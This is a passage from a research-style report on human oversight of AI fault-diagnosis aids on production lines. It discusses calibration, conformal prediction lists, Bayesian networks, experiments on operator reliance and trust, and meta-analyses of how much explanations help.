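The correction may fail when the product changes. Suppose an aid correctly displays an 80% chance of a soiled belt when the line runs milk chocolate. If dark chocolate halves the odds of a soiled belt, the same readings should now give 67%, but an aid with no information about the product will still display 80%. If the new product soils belts more often, the aid would be underconfident about the belt. However, a product change usually also brings patterns that the network has never seen, and it misclassifies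 them with percentages as high as before.

In an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an aid, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), warning people about bad calibration helped them notice that the aid's confidence was wrong, but they then relied on the aid too little, and their decisions didn't improve. A plant that has just switched to dark chocolate would therefore do better to hide the confidence percentage until engineers have recalibrated it than to display it with a warning.

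### Lists that include the cause nine times out of ten

Conformal prediction turns a model's percentages into a list of causes that includes the true one with a chosen probability, even if the percentages are badly calibrated. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers take n past cases with known causes that the model did not see in training. They give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true cause, so a high score means that the model did badly. For a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position

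⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the aid lists every cause to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

| Soiled belt | Wrong filling temperature | Hollow bottoms | Lost vacuum | List on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 6% | 4% | 2% | Soiled belt |
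| 60% | 22% | 13% | 5% | Soiled belt, wrong filling temperature |
| 30% | 27% | 23% | 20% | All four |

The method relies on how the new case's score ranks among all 100 scores, its own included. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor model still reaches the 90% target, but its lists of possible diagnoses are longer.

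The length of the list therefore shows the operator how uncertain the model is. The list can even be empty when the probability is spread over many causes, for instance eight causes at 12.5% each. An empty list is a useful sign that the situation may be unfamiliar. When the list is long, a broader category may help. *OperAItor* prompts its language model to classify each suspected fault as a sensor, actuator, equipment or process fault. If all the causes on a long list are equipment faults, the operator at least knows where to look.

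The number of past cases limits what the method can guarantee. With only 17 cases for caramel chocolate, a 90% target uses the largest score, so one badly misjudged case can make every later list long. A 95% target would need an 18th score, which doesn't exist, so the aid has to list every cause at every stop. The true success rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 cases and about one with 999, depending on which cases the engineers happened to collect.

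**An average, not a promise for this stop.** Hullman and colleagues note that applied research occasionally treats the 90% as if it held for each individual list. It applies only to the average over many cases, so the lists can do well on easy faults and badly on hard ones. If 80% of faults are easy and their lists include the cause 98% of the time, lists for the hard faults need to include it only 58% of the time, since

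0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) proposes balancing the two by considering the model's confidence and how highly it ranks the true answer. Engineers can also calibrate separately for each product, but each product then needs enough cases of its own.

A bare list also doesn't show how likely each cause is, and the operator needs to know this to decide what to check first. Suppose a soiled belt has a probability of 60% and takes 60 seconds to check, while lost vacuum has a probability of 30% and takes 10 seconds. Checking the belt first takes 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 seconds on average, if each check is conclusive and the operator stops after finding the cause. Checking the vacuum first takes 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 52 seconds, so the operator should start there even though lost vacuum is less likely. If its probability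 were 5%, the operator should start with the belt. The operator can choose the better order only if the screen shows at least rough probabilities with the list.

### Fault diagnosis on a different machine

The argument about ranks fails if new cases differ systematically from the old ones. It requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases, including the new one, carries no information. This condition may not hold if the old cases come from milk chocolate and the new one from dark chocolate, or if a repair took place between them.

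A change of test rig can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks on vibration data from one rig to distinguish a normal bearing from three kinds of damage, then tested them on data from another. They also repeated the experiment with the rigs swapped. Accuracy on the unfamiliar rig was between 24% and 36%, compared with 25% for guessing.

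The researchers then recalibrated the lists with labelled cases from the new rig. For all the networks, the lists now included the true condition at least as often as the target required. But with a target of 90%, the lists gave an operator almost no help, because they contained between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four possible conditions on average. An aid that ignored the vibrations and chose conditions at random would need to list 3.6 on average to reach 90%, and three of the ten combinations of network and rig produced longer lists than that.

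Mei and colleagues also propose reporting a fault whenever the list contains a fault label, and they state that the false alarm rate then stays within the chosen risk. This doesn't follow from the guarantee, which ensures only that a healthy bearing's list will usually include "normal". A healthy bearing with the list "normal, damaged inner ring" would still set off an alarm. Since only one of the four labels is "normal", every list with two or more labels contains a fault. Lists of three or four labels would therefore cause false alarms for most healthy bearings. A screen should show a list with both "normal" and a fault label as undecided.

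Recalibration can also hide uneven performance. According to *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), when a model's training data differ from the data used for calibration, some cases can get needlessly long lists while others systematically get lists that omit the true answer, even if the lists include it at exactly the target rate on average.

Another approach adjusts the threshold continually, lengthening the lists after they have missed the true answer too often. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried this on business data that changed with the COVID-19 pandemic. The adjustment restored the average success rate after a severe change, but made the lists much less informative. Statistical tests for a change were of little use in predicting failures, because they detected a change in every task,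 whether the lists had failed catastrophically or held up well. On a production line, continual adjustment would also require someone to confirm the true cause after each stop.

Engineers have nevertheless begun to build the method into diagnostic systems. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), on space launchers, suggests using it to recognise rare or unknown faults, but acknowledges that the guarantee holds only on average and that accuracy may drop when new data differ a lot from the calibration data. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) applies it to the machines that move railway points. With a risk of 5%, the system derives a confidence level from the list and shows it to maintenance staff with the type of anomaly and the raw signal, so that experienced staff can form their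 own opinion. The confidence level needs a careful label, because staff could easily mistake it for the probability that this particular diagnosis is right.

### Experiments with people

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 450 people to test whether such lists improve decisions. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They received no help, a list of the model's top three answers, or a conformal list. Both kinds of list included the right answer about equally often, but the conformal lists varied in length and averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

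In all three tasks, people with conformal lists were significantly more accurate than people with three fixed answers. In the emotion task, people with conformal lists were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those with fixed answers. The benefit was greatest when the list contained a single answer. The lists did not consistently make people faster, which matters when a stop lasts two minutes.

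However, the model's first choice alone was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, and it was also more accurate than people with lists in the task with names. The experimenters deliberately withheld the model's ranking, so people had to choose among the listed answers without the model's most useful information. The results are a good reason to prefer lists of varying length to lists of fixed length, but not to hide which cause the model ranks as most likely.

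Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal lists with displays that include the model's percentages. Their 600 participants labelled 16 images each, choosing from a large set of labels. They worked either with no help or with one of three displays: the model's top answer with its percentage, its top ten with percentages, or a conformal list. The researchers had added blur, snow or frost to 12 of the images to make them unlike the model's training data.

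People with conformal lists were less accurate than people with the top answers on ordinary images, but more accurate on altered images, where the model's percentages were unreliable. The alterations could have broken the guarantee, but the lists still often included the right label. However, they became much longer, and even for unaltered images, about 5% of them had more than 100 labels. A fault catalogue is usually shorter, but an operator still can't work through 20 causes during a short stop.

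These results suggest that a conformal list is most useful just after a change of product, when the percentages are least reliable, but the guarantee is also weakest then. Zhang and colleagues may have been lucky that their lists grew enough to compensate for the change. If a change left the readings looking familiar, the lists would not grow at all.

### Bayesian networks in a simulated control room

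A Bayesian network calculates probabilities from a diagram of causes and effects. Each box in the diagram has a table that gives the probability of its states for every combination of its causes. On the chocolate line, one table might state that the motor current is high in 80% of cases with a soiled belt and in 10% of cases without one. If the other signals leave odds of 3 to 1 for a soiled belt over a wrong filling temperature, the network would give these results:

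| Motor current | Odds of a soiled belt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 × 0.8/0.1 = 24 | 96% |
| Normal | 3 × 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.67 | 40% |
| No reading | 3 | 75% |

A missing reading needs no special treatment in the network because it leaves the odds unchanged. An engineer can inspect and correct each table, but the probabilities are calibrated only if the tables are right. If a high current occurs in 30% of cases without a soiled belt, the odds in the first row should be 8 and the probability should be 89% instead of 96%.

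An experiment with 48 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, tested support from such a network in a simulated chemical plant. All dealt with the same three faults, 25 with the support and 23 without. In one scenario, too little nitrogen flowed into a tank although the automatic control was on. This conflicted with the flow the network predicted, but the conflict disappeared if the control valve was assumed to have failed. When the flow was still too low ten seconds later, the software changed its diagnosis to a failure of the primary system and recommended switching to the backup. The volunteers with the support received the diagnosis, its possible consequences and a procedure to follow.

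People with the support reacted significantly faster in two of the three scenarios. In the third, more complex scenario, the groups did not differ significantly. People with the support were less frustrated, but overall workload scores were about the same in both groups. People with the support also scored significantly lower on situation awareness when the researchers asked them about the plant during the scenarios, although the two groups rated their own awareness similarly.

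This fits the finding by Müller, Gögel and Bönsel that a ready-made interpretation speeds people up but prevents them from learning about causes. However, the experiment compared the support only with no support, so it can't show whether people would have understood more if the screen had also displayed the second most likely fault or the probabilities behind the recommendation.

The researchers recommend this kind of support when time is short, and the ordinary procedures when operators have time to diagnose the problem themselves. That division may be sensible in a control room. On packaging lines, where operators clear most faults in under two minutes, they would use the support nearly all the time and practice diagnosis mainly during long stops, when an error has the worst consequences.

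## Whether transparency leads operators to rely on the aid when they should

After reading the aid's diagnosis, an operator must either act on it or keep looking. Transparency improves this decision if it leads operators to accept more of the correct diagnoses or fewer of the wrong ones. Many experiments instead measure how much people say they trust the aid, which is easier but does not show whether they rely on it when they should.

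### Trust, reliance and compliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it also depends on factors such as workload and people's confidence in their own ability. An operator may trust the aid but have no time to open it, or distrust it but follow it because they have no better idea.

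Some researchers divide this behaviour into compliance, when an operator acts because the aid has raised an alarm, and reliance, when an operator does nothing because the aid is silent. An operator who stops the line to clean a belt that the aid reports as soiled is complying, while one who ignores the belt all morning because no report has come is relying on the aid. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed faults mainly reduce reliance. After a stop, however, the operator usually has a diagnosis to accept or reject, so the broader meaning of reliance, acting on the aid's output, is enough here.

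Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting automation that would help. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

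Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Specificity can refer to the aid's functions or to changes over time.

| Property | Meaning | Example on the chocolate line |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Trust matches what the aid can do | The aid is right 75% of the time, and the operator expects about 75% |
| Resolution | Trust varies as much as the aid's capability does | The aid is right 90% of the time for milk chocolate and 50% for caramel, and the operator expects a similar difference |
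| Functional specificity | Trust applies to particular functions | The operator trusts the aid to recognise lost vacuum but not a wrong filling temperature |
| Temporal specificity | Trust follows changes over time | The operator trusts the aid less while the motor current sensor is broken |

Operators need more than trust that is well calibrated on average, because an operator who expects the aid's average accuracy for both products has no reason to treat a caramel diagnosis more carefully. Operators can learn the average from experience, so transparency is more useful when it helps them see that a particular diagnosis is more or less reliable than usual.

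Higher reported trust therefore does not in itself show that a display has succeeded. A display that leads operators to believe the aid is 90% reliable on caramel makes their decisions worse. High trust is not necessarily a bad sign, either. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

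Better-calibrated confidence may also leave behaviour unchanged. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke of people advised by an expert system. Giving people information about the system brought their confidence in it closer to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

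### Scoring right and wrong diagnoses separately

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know how often people accept the aid's diagnosis when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an aid makes 100 diagnoses, 80 of them right, and a plant compares a display that shows only the diagnosis with two more informative displays. A decision is correct if the operator accepts a right diagnosis or rejects a wrong one.

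| Display | Right diagnoses accepted (of 80) | Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Display A | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| Display B | 68 | 4 | 84 |

Display A raises the number of correct decisions from 70 to 78, and operators would probably report more trust in the aid. But they have only become more willing to accept whatever the aid suggests, and accepting every diagnosis would have given them 80 correct decisions. With display B, operators accept 72 diagnoses, hardly more than the 70 they accepted without it, but they are much better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

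The difference matters when the aid gets worse. If a new product reduced the aid's accuracy to 50% and operators kept the same habits, they would make 52.5 correct decisions in 100 with display A, fewer than the 62.5 they would make with the diagnosis alone. With display B, they would make 82.5.

In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) reports an air traffic control experiment in which people looking for conflicts between aircraft were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was correct, but made more errors when it was incorrect. The two scores should be kept separate because a single average would depend on how often the aid happened to be wrong.

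An operator who agrees with the aid may have reached the same diagnosis alone, so agreement does not prove reliance. Researchers can ask for the operator's own diagnosis first and count how often the aid changes it, but committing to an answer may alter how people treat the advice. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps only if the operator then finds the right cause, so a study should also record the final diagnosis. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured how often people verified the advice, as well as the accuracy and speed of their decisions.

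A plant could collect such scores during production if somebody confirmed the true cause after each stop. It would need about 80 wrong diagnoses with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in how often operators accept them. If a shift has 48 stops and the aid is wrong at a tenth of them, it gives about five wrong diagnoses per shift, so the comparison would take about 17 shifts per display. It would take longer with only a few operators, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

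### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so an operator who accepts a diagnosis without checking it isn't necessarily careless. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one and c the cost of a check. If the check always exposes a wrong diagnosis, it pays when

(1 − p) × L > c, which means p < 1 − c/L.

If a wrong repair wastes 12 minutes and a check takes one, checking saves time on average as long as the aid is right less than about 92% of the time. Skipping the check wastes an average of 2.4 minutes per stop if the aid is right 80% of the time, but only 0.6 minutes if it is right 95% of the time.

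Real checks miss some errors, which lowers the threshold. A check that catches 60% of wrong diagnoses is worthwhile only while the aid is less than about 86% reliable, since 1 − 1/(0.6 × 12) ≈ 0.86. The threshold falls further if the check sometimes leads the operator to reject a correct diagnosis.

In two-minute stoppages, a mistake usually wastes little time. If wiping the wrong belt wastes two minutes and a check takes one, checking saves time on average only when the aid is right less than half the time. If the check is a ten-second glance at the belt, it saves time whenever the aid is right less than about 92% of the time. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the time it takes to the time a mistake wastes, so a designer can make it worthwhile at short stops by making it faster, for instance by naming the one thing to look at.

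Some short stops still deserve a longer check. In the yoghurt plant, clearing the fallen trays took little time, but they fell again seven minutes later. A wrong diagnosis that lets a two-minute stop recur ten times wastes 20 minutes, so a one-minute check saves time on average if the aid is less than 95% reliable. A recurring symptom is therefore a good reason to stop accepting the same diagnosis. Irreversible actions need even more caution. If flushing a container of milk by mistake did as much damage as 500 minutes of lost production, a one-minute check would be worthwhile until the aid was 99.8% reliable.

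The probability in the rule is the probability for this particular stop, and transparency can help operators judge it. Suppose the aid is right at 97% of ordinary stops. At one stop in ten, a sensor has failed or the product is new, and the aid is right only 70% of the time. Its average reliability is 94.3%, so an operator who knows only the average should never check. With the 12-minute repair and the one-minute check, the average cost per stop would be as follows:

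| Strategy | Average cost per stop |
|---|---|
| Never check | 0.057 × 12 ≈ 0.68 minutes |
| Always check | 1 minute |
| Check only at the unusual stops | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.03 × 12 ≈ 0.42 minutes |

A display that identifies the unusual stops saves about 16 seconds per stop compared with never checking, or about 12 minutes in a shift with 48 stops. The saving disappears if operators take longer than that to read the display at each stop. A short warning at five stops a shift could easily save more time than it takes to read, whereas a full explanation at all 48 might not.

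Operators in a hurry may not rely on the aid when they should. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports experiments in which time pressure lowered the quality of decisions, and an aid could reduce this effect only if its advice agreed with the person's own assessment. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and time pressure did not simply make them accept its advice.

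### People who look at contrary evidence and miss it

The cross-checking rule depends on people noticing what a check reveals. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using automated fault diagnosis in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students had to identify and repair faults such as blocked valves, leaks and defective sensors. Forty-two had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and 14 worked without one.

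The students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then remained visible for ten seconds, so the software recorded which ones they opened. The researchers told them the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and instructed them to check every diagnosis. During the experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong.

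When the aid was right, students who had it diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. But 18 of the 42 students with the aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified that fault correctly. Each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the 43% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 58%.

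Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Students who noticed the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, apparently because something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the diagnoses were right.

To find out what people had taken in, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation in a second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of 88 students, 11 accepted it:

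| What happened | Students |
|---|---|
| They did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| They opened all of them but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| They knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students in the second row reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow they had looked at was much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

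These results are a serious problem for any display that only makes the data available, because an operator can open the motor current, see 2.0 amperes and still accept a diagnosis of a soiled belt. Software could make the conflict harder to miss by showing the reading expected under the diagnosis beside the measured one, for instance "Soiled belt: current should be high. Measured: normal." It could also prompt the operator to enter the reading before it displays the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues tested neither idea, and the second would add time to every stop.

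In the second experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted a later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before its final mistake made no significant difference.

Among students who worked through the longer session, trust fell sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly. They still checked almost everything they needed to, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. Someone who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the students were becoming less careful.

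A plant could apply this by including some wrong diagnoses when it trains operators on recorded faults. Such training may become more important as aids improve, because operators will see fewer mistakes during production. However, the experimental sessions lasted only hours, and an operator may work with an aid for years. More checking is not always better, either. The aid in the first experiment was right in 18 of 19 cases and a repair took only a minute, so a full check would hardly have been worthwhile for the time saved alone. The students had other reasons to check, namely their instructions and the danger to a crew. But those who looked at the information without taking it in spent time checking and were no better protected against a wrong diagnosis.

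The aids in these experiments gave a diagnosis without reasons. One version also recommended actions, and another carried them out after the student confirmed them. The number of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, in which wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do. An aid that suggests a remedy may therefore need to be easier to check than one that only names a cause, although the evidence is mixed.

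### Transparency in control rooms and maintenance

The most realistic tests of transparency put licensed operating crews in full-scope simulators of nuclear power plants. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies. In the first two, displays showed what automation was doing to individual components through means such as controllers, automatic programs and interlocks, which block an action under certain conditions. The crews performed better with this information. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity, but the benefit did not reappear.

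The component displays probably helped because they showed facts about the plant as well as about the automation. If a pump will not start, an interlock may be the reason, so showing the interlock helps the operator find the cause. On a packaging line, a message that the controller has slowed a conveyor could help in the same way. A display of how an aid weighted its cues does not give the operator such facts about the machine.

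Hidden automation can be disastrous. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers deliberately made an automatic flight-control function invisible to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed. This case strongly supports telling operators that automation is acting on their machine, but it gives weaker support for explaining every suggestion.

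An experiment on a maintenance aid came closer to fault diagnosis. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, used data from a hydraulic system with a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure. A machine learning model predicted the condition of each component. Twenty-four chemical engineering students had to decide whether to replace a component immediately, expect to replace it or leave it alone.

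Rajabiyazdi and colleagues presented the aid's rationale as a graph of how much each feature counted, as decision rules, or as both. Rajabiyazdi (2023) explains in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* that they limited the number and depth of the model's decision trees to make it easier to understand, and used knowledge of the hydraulic process to choose its features and thresholds. Even so, they found no significant effects on the students' decision accuracy, reliance, trust, workload or self-confidence.

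This is evidence against a large benefit but provides little evidence about a small one. An experiment in which 24 people each try two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is at least about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the change between people. The students also had no obvious source of information beyond the data in front of them, whereas a maintenance technician who had heard the pump could have compared the rationale with what they heard.

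Two Australian studies found clearer benefits. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people managed missions of uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with an aid's advice. When the aid was more transparent, they used its advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported a lower workload and more trust. The researchers also gave some participants feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve their use of the advice. Operators diagnosing industrial faults may likewise gain little from a general reminder to be careful.

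Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, again found that people used an aid more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose how much information to see did not improve on a fixed setting. Hiding details until the operator asks for them may still keep a screen tidy, but this result gives no reason to expect that it leads to better decisions.

### What the reviews and meta-analyses found

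Reviews of this research reach different conclusions partly because they combine the studies in different ways. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 studies and found promising effects on performance and situation awareness, generally without a higher workload. Their review was narrative, so it did not estimate the average size of the effect. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) reviewed 81 studies statistically, but Rajabiyazdi points out that they did not say on what basis they compared the studies, and that statistics support only some of their claims about performance, workload, trust and situation awareness. The larger number of studies therefore doesn't make their conclusions more reliable.

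Rajabiyazdi's search found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Far fewer were similar enough to combine, and in her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, an analysis of ten comparable studies could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that disappointing results went unpublished. She concluded that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle. It may still work in particular settings.

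The most precise estimate concerns explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people had to choose among given options. One comparison, with 4,589 participants, set aids that explained their output against no aid. The other, with 7,706 participants, set them against aids that gave no explanation. The effects are in standard deviations of people's performance:

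| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aid with explanations against no aid | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Aid with explanations against aid without | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If the standard deviation of operators' accuracy is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 points, or less than half a diagnosis in a shift with 48 stops. Most of the gain over having no aid seems to come from the suggestions themselves.

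Explanations had a larger average effect in studies with a higher risk of bias. The effect was 0.05 where the risk was low, 0.11 where there were some concerns and 0.28 where the risk was high. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show the influence of each input, those that show what would have changed the output and those that present similar examples. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, covered 14 papers and also found an average effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The later version covered nearly twice as many papers, which narrowed the interval but did not increase the estimate.

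Even when the average effect is small, some displays can be useful and others harmful. If the true effect varied between settings around an average of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.2, explanations would reduce performance in about a third of settings. A plant that is about to buy an aid therefore cannot tell from the average whether explanations would improve or reduce performance there.

### Why the results differ

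Differences between the tasks could plausibly explain the mixed results, although the meta-analysis did not test this. In the vehicle experiments, people could compare the reasons for the advice with the needs of the mission. This may be why the reasons helped them, as Fok and Weld's theory of verification would predict. The students with the hydraulic data could see how much a feature counted, but that did not tell them whether the component was worn. In the third nuclear study, the crews had to follow automation through a procedure rather than judge one suggestion. Haag similarly argues that an explanation helps when its form fits the task.

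Participants also differed in how much knowledge they brought to the task. Licensed crews know their plant, whereas students know only what the experimenters teach them. Of the ten studies in Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis, eight required intermediate skill, one basic and one high. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how transparency would affect a seasonal worker or an operator with 20 years on the same machine. Even trained people can have very different jobs. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, for example, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a ship's autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings.

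The reliability of the aid can change the result even if people respond to the display in exactly the same way. Suppose explanations make people accept ten percentage points more of all diagnoses, right or wrong. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises by

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

If a display makes operators equally more likely to accept right and wrong suggestions, overall accuracy doesn't change with an aid that is right half the time, and it falls with a worse aid. Experimenters often include more wrong suggestions than a working aid would make, because they need enough of them to analyse. Haag measures overall accuracy, so his average combines gains on right suggestions with losses on wrong ones. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) also note that unreliable aids can increase disuse and highly reliable ones misuse, so a display may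 have to correct disuse in one plant and misuse in another.

Researchers use the word "transparency" for very different kinds of information. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the three-level model by Chen and colleagues, which distinguishes an agent's proposed action, its reasoning and its predicted outcome. Performance sometimes improved from level to level, as the model predicts, but not always, and the effects on workload and situation awareness were mostly weak. The experiments also assigned content to the levels inconsistently, even within a single design. Rajabiyazdi found that different ways of implementing transparency led to contradictory results even in similar contexts, according to TorCHI's announcement of her talk.

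The explanations in Haag's meta-analysis concern the inputs the model used or similar cases. They do not include a notice that a sensor has failed, that the product is new or that the aid has no reading for the filling temperature. Their small average effect is a good reason to doubt that another chart of influential inputs will help operators much, but it does not show whether telling operators what the aid lacks would help. Giving people that kind of information reduced errors in one of the forecasting experiments but made little difference to house price predictions.

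There is much less evidence from production. The experiments with heatmaps on circuit boards and boxes on chocolate moulds both concern finding a visible defect. An operator who has to explain why the chocolate bars keep breaking may need evidence from another machine or an earlier hour. A display that speeds up inspection could therefore still fail to improve diagnosis.

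## What human oversight demands of the screen, the job and the law

An operator may see on the screen that the aid has misdiagnosed a fault and still follow its suggestion because the job allows no alternative. Human oversight therefore requires more than a good display. The person in charge needs information about the aid and the process, the competence to interpret it, time to check, authority to override the aid, and a way to report its errors so that someone corrects them.

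| Condition | On the chocolate line | Who mainly provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows that the aid has no reading for the filling temperature | Manufacturer of the aid |
| Competence | The operator knows that a filling at the wrong temperature can crack bars | Plant |
| Time | The line can stay stopped while the operator breaks a bar open | Plant |
| Authority | The operator may reject the suggestion and have the filling corrected | Plant |
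| Reporting | The operator records the wrong diagnosis, and an engineer follows it up | Both |

A gap in one condition limits what the others can achieve. Suppose a plant meets each of the five conditions at 90% of the stops where the aid is wrong, independently of the others. It then meets all five at 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of these stops. If operators have the authority to override the aid at only 30% of these stops, that share falls to about 20%, and perfect information would raise it only to about 22%.

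Operators who have authority over a system but lack information about it may stop using it. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) cites experience with model-predictive control, which calculates control actions from a model of the process. Operators may lose confidence in it and switch it off. The researchers, most of whom work for the automation company ABB, expect operators to do the same with AI that gives no explanations.

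### An operator judged on minutes of downtime

Suppose the chocolate line makes 500 bars a minute, 5% of them are breaking, and six hours of the shift remain. The aid suggests that the cause is a dirty belt, which takes two minutes to wipe. The operator has felt the soft fillings and knows that the cause is the filling temperature, but correcting it would stop the line for 15 minutes.

| Decision | Recorded downtime | Bars lost |
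|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid | 2 minutes | 1,000 during the stop and 9,000 broken afterwards |
| Override the aid | 15 minutes | 7,500 during the stop |

Overriding the aid saves 2,500 bars but adds 13 minutes of downtime to the operator's record. If the plant judges operators on downtime alone, this operator has a good reason to follow the aid and wipe a belt that is already clean. A better display would not remove that reason, because the operator already knows the diagnosis is wrong.

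Operators are rarely so certain. Let q be the probability that the operator is right about the filling, and suppose that after a mistaken override somebody still has to wipe the belt. Overriding loses fewer bars when

7,500 + 1,000(1 − q) < 1,000 + 9,000q,

which means that q must be above 75%. On the downtime record, overriding costs between 13 and 15 minutes more whatever the value of q, so it never pays.

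A plant could count broken bars as well as minutes stopped, which would bring the operator's interests closer to the plant's. Exempting every override from the record would be simpler, but it would encourage operators to make long stops on a hunch. A reasonable compromise might be to record short checks separately and not hold them against anyone.

Whether people report errors also depends on what happens to their reports. At Texas City, staff had reported the inaccurate level sensor before the startup, but supervisors postponed the repair. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025), recommends letting people report errors directly on the live display and showing them what their reports have changed. Retraining a complex model can take hours or days, according to the guidebook, so an aid that an operator corrects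 at 10:05 may repeat its mistake at 10:12. The screen should at least show the earlier correction beside the new suggestion.

Operators' reports can also be wrong. According to the guidebook, operators may label similar situations differently, and their experience should affect how much each report counts. This weighting would filter out some mistakes, but it could also discard a correct report from a seasonal worker who happened to look at the belt. Where an inspection can settle the matter, its result is a better guide than the operator's experience.

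### Supervising a task one no longer practises

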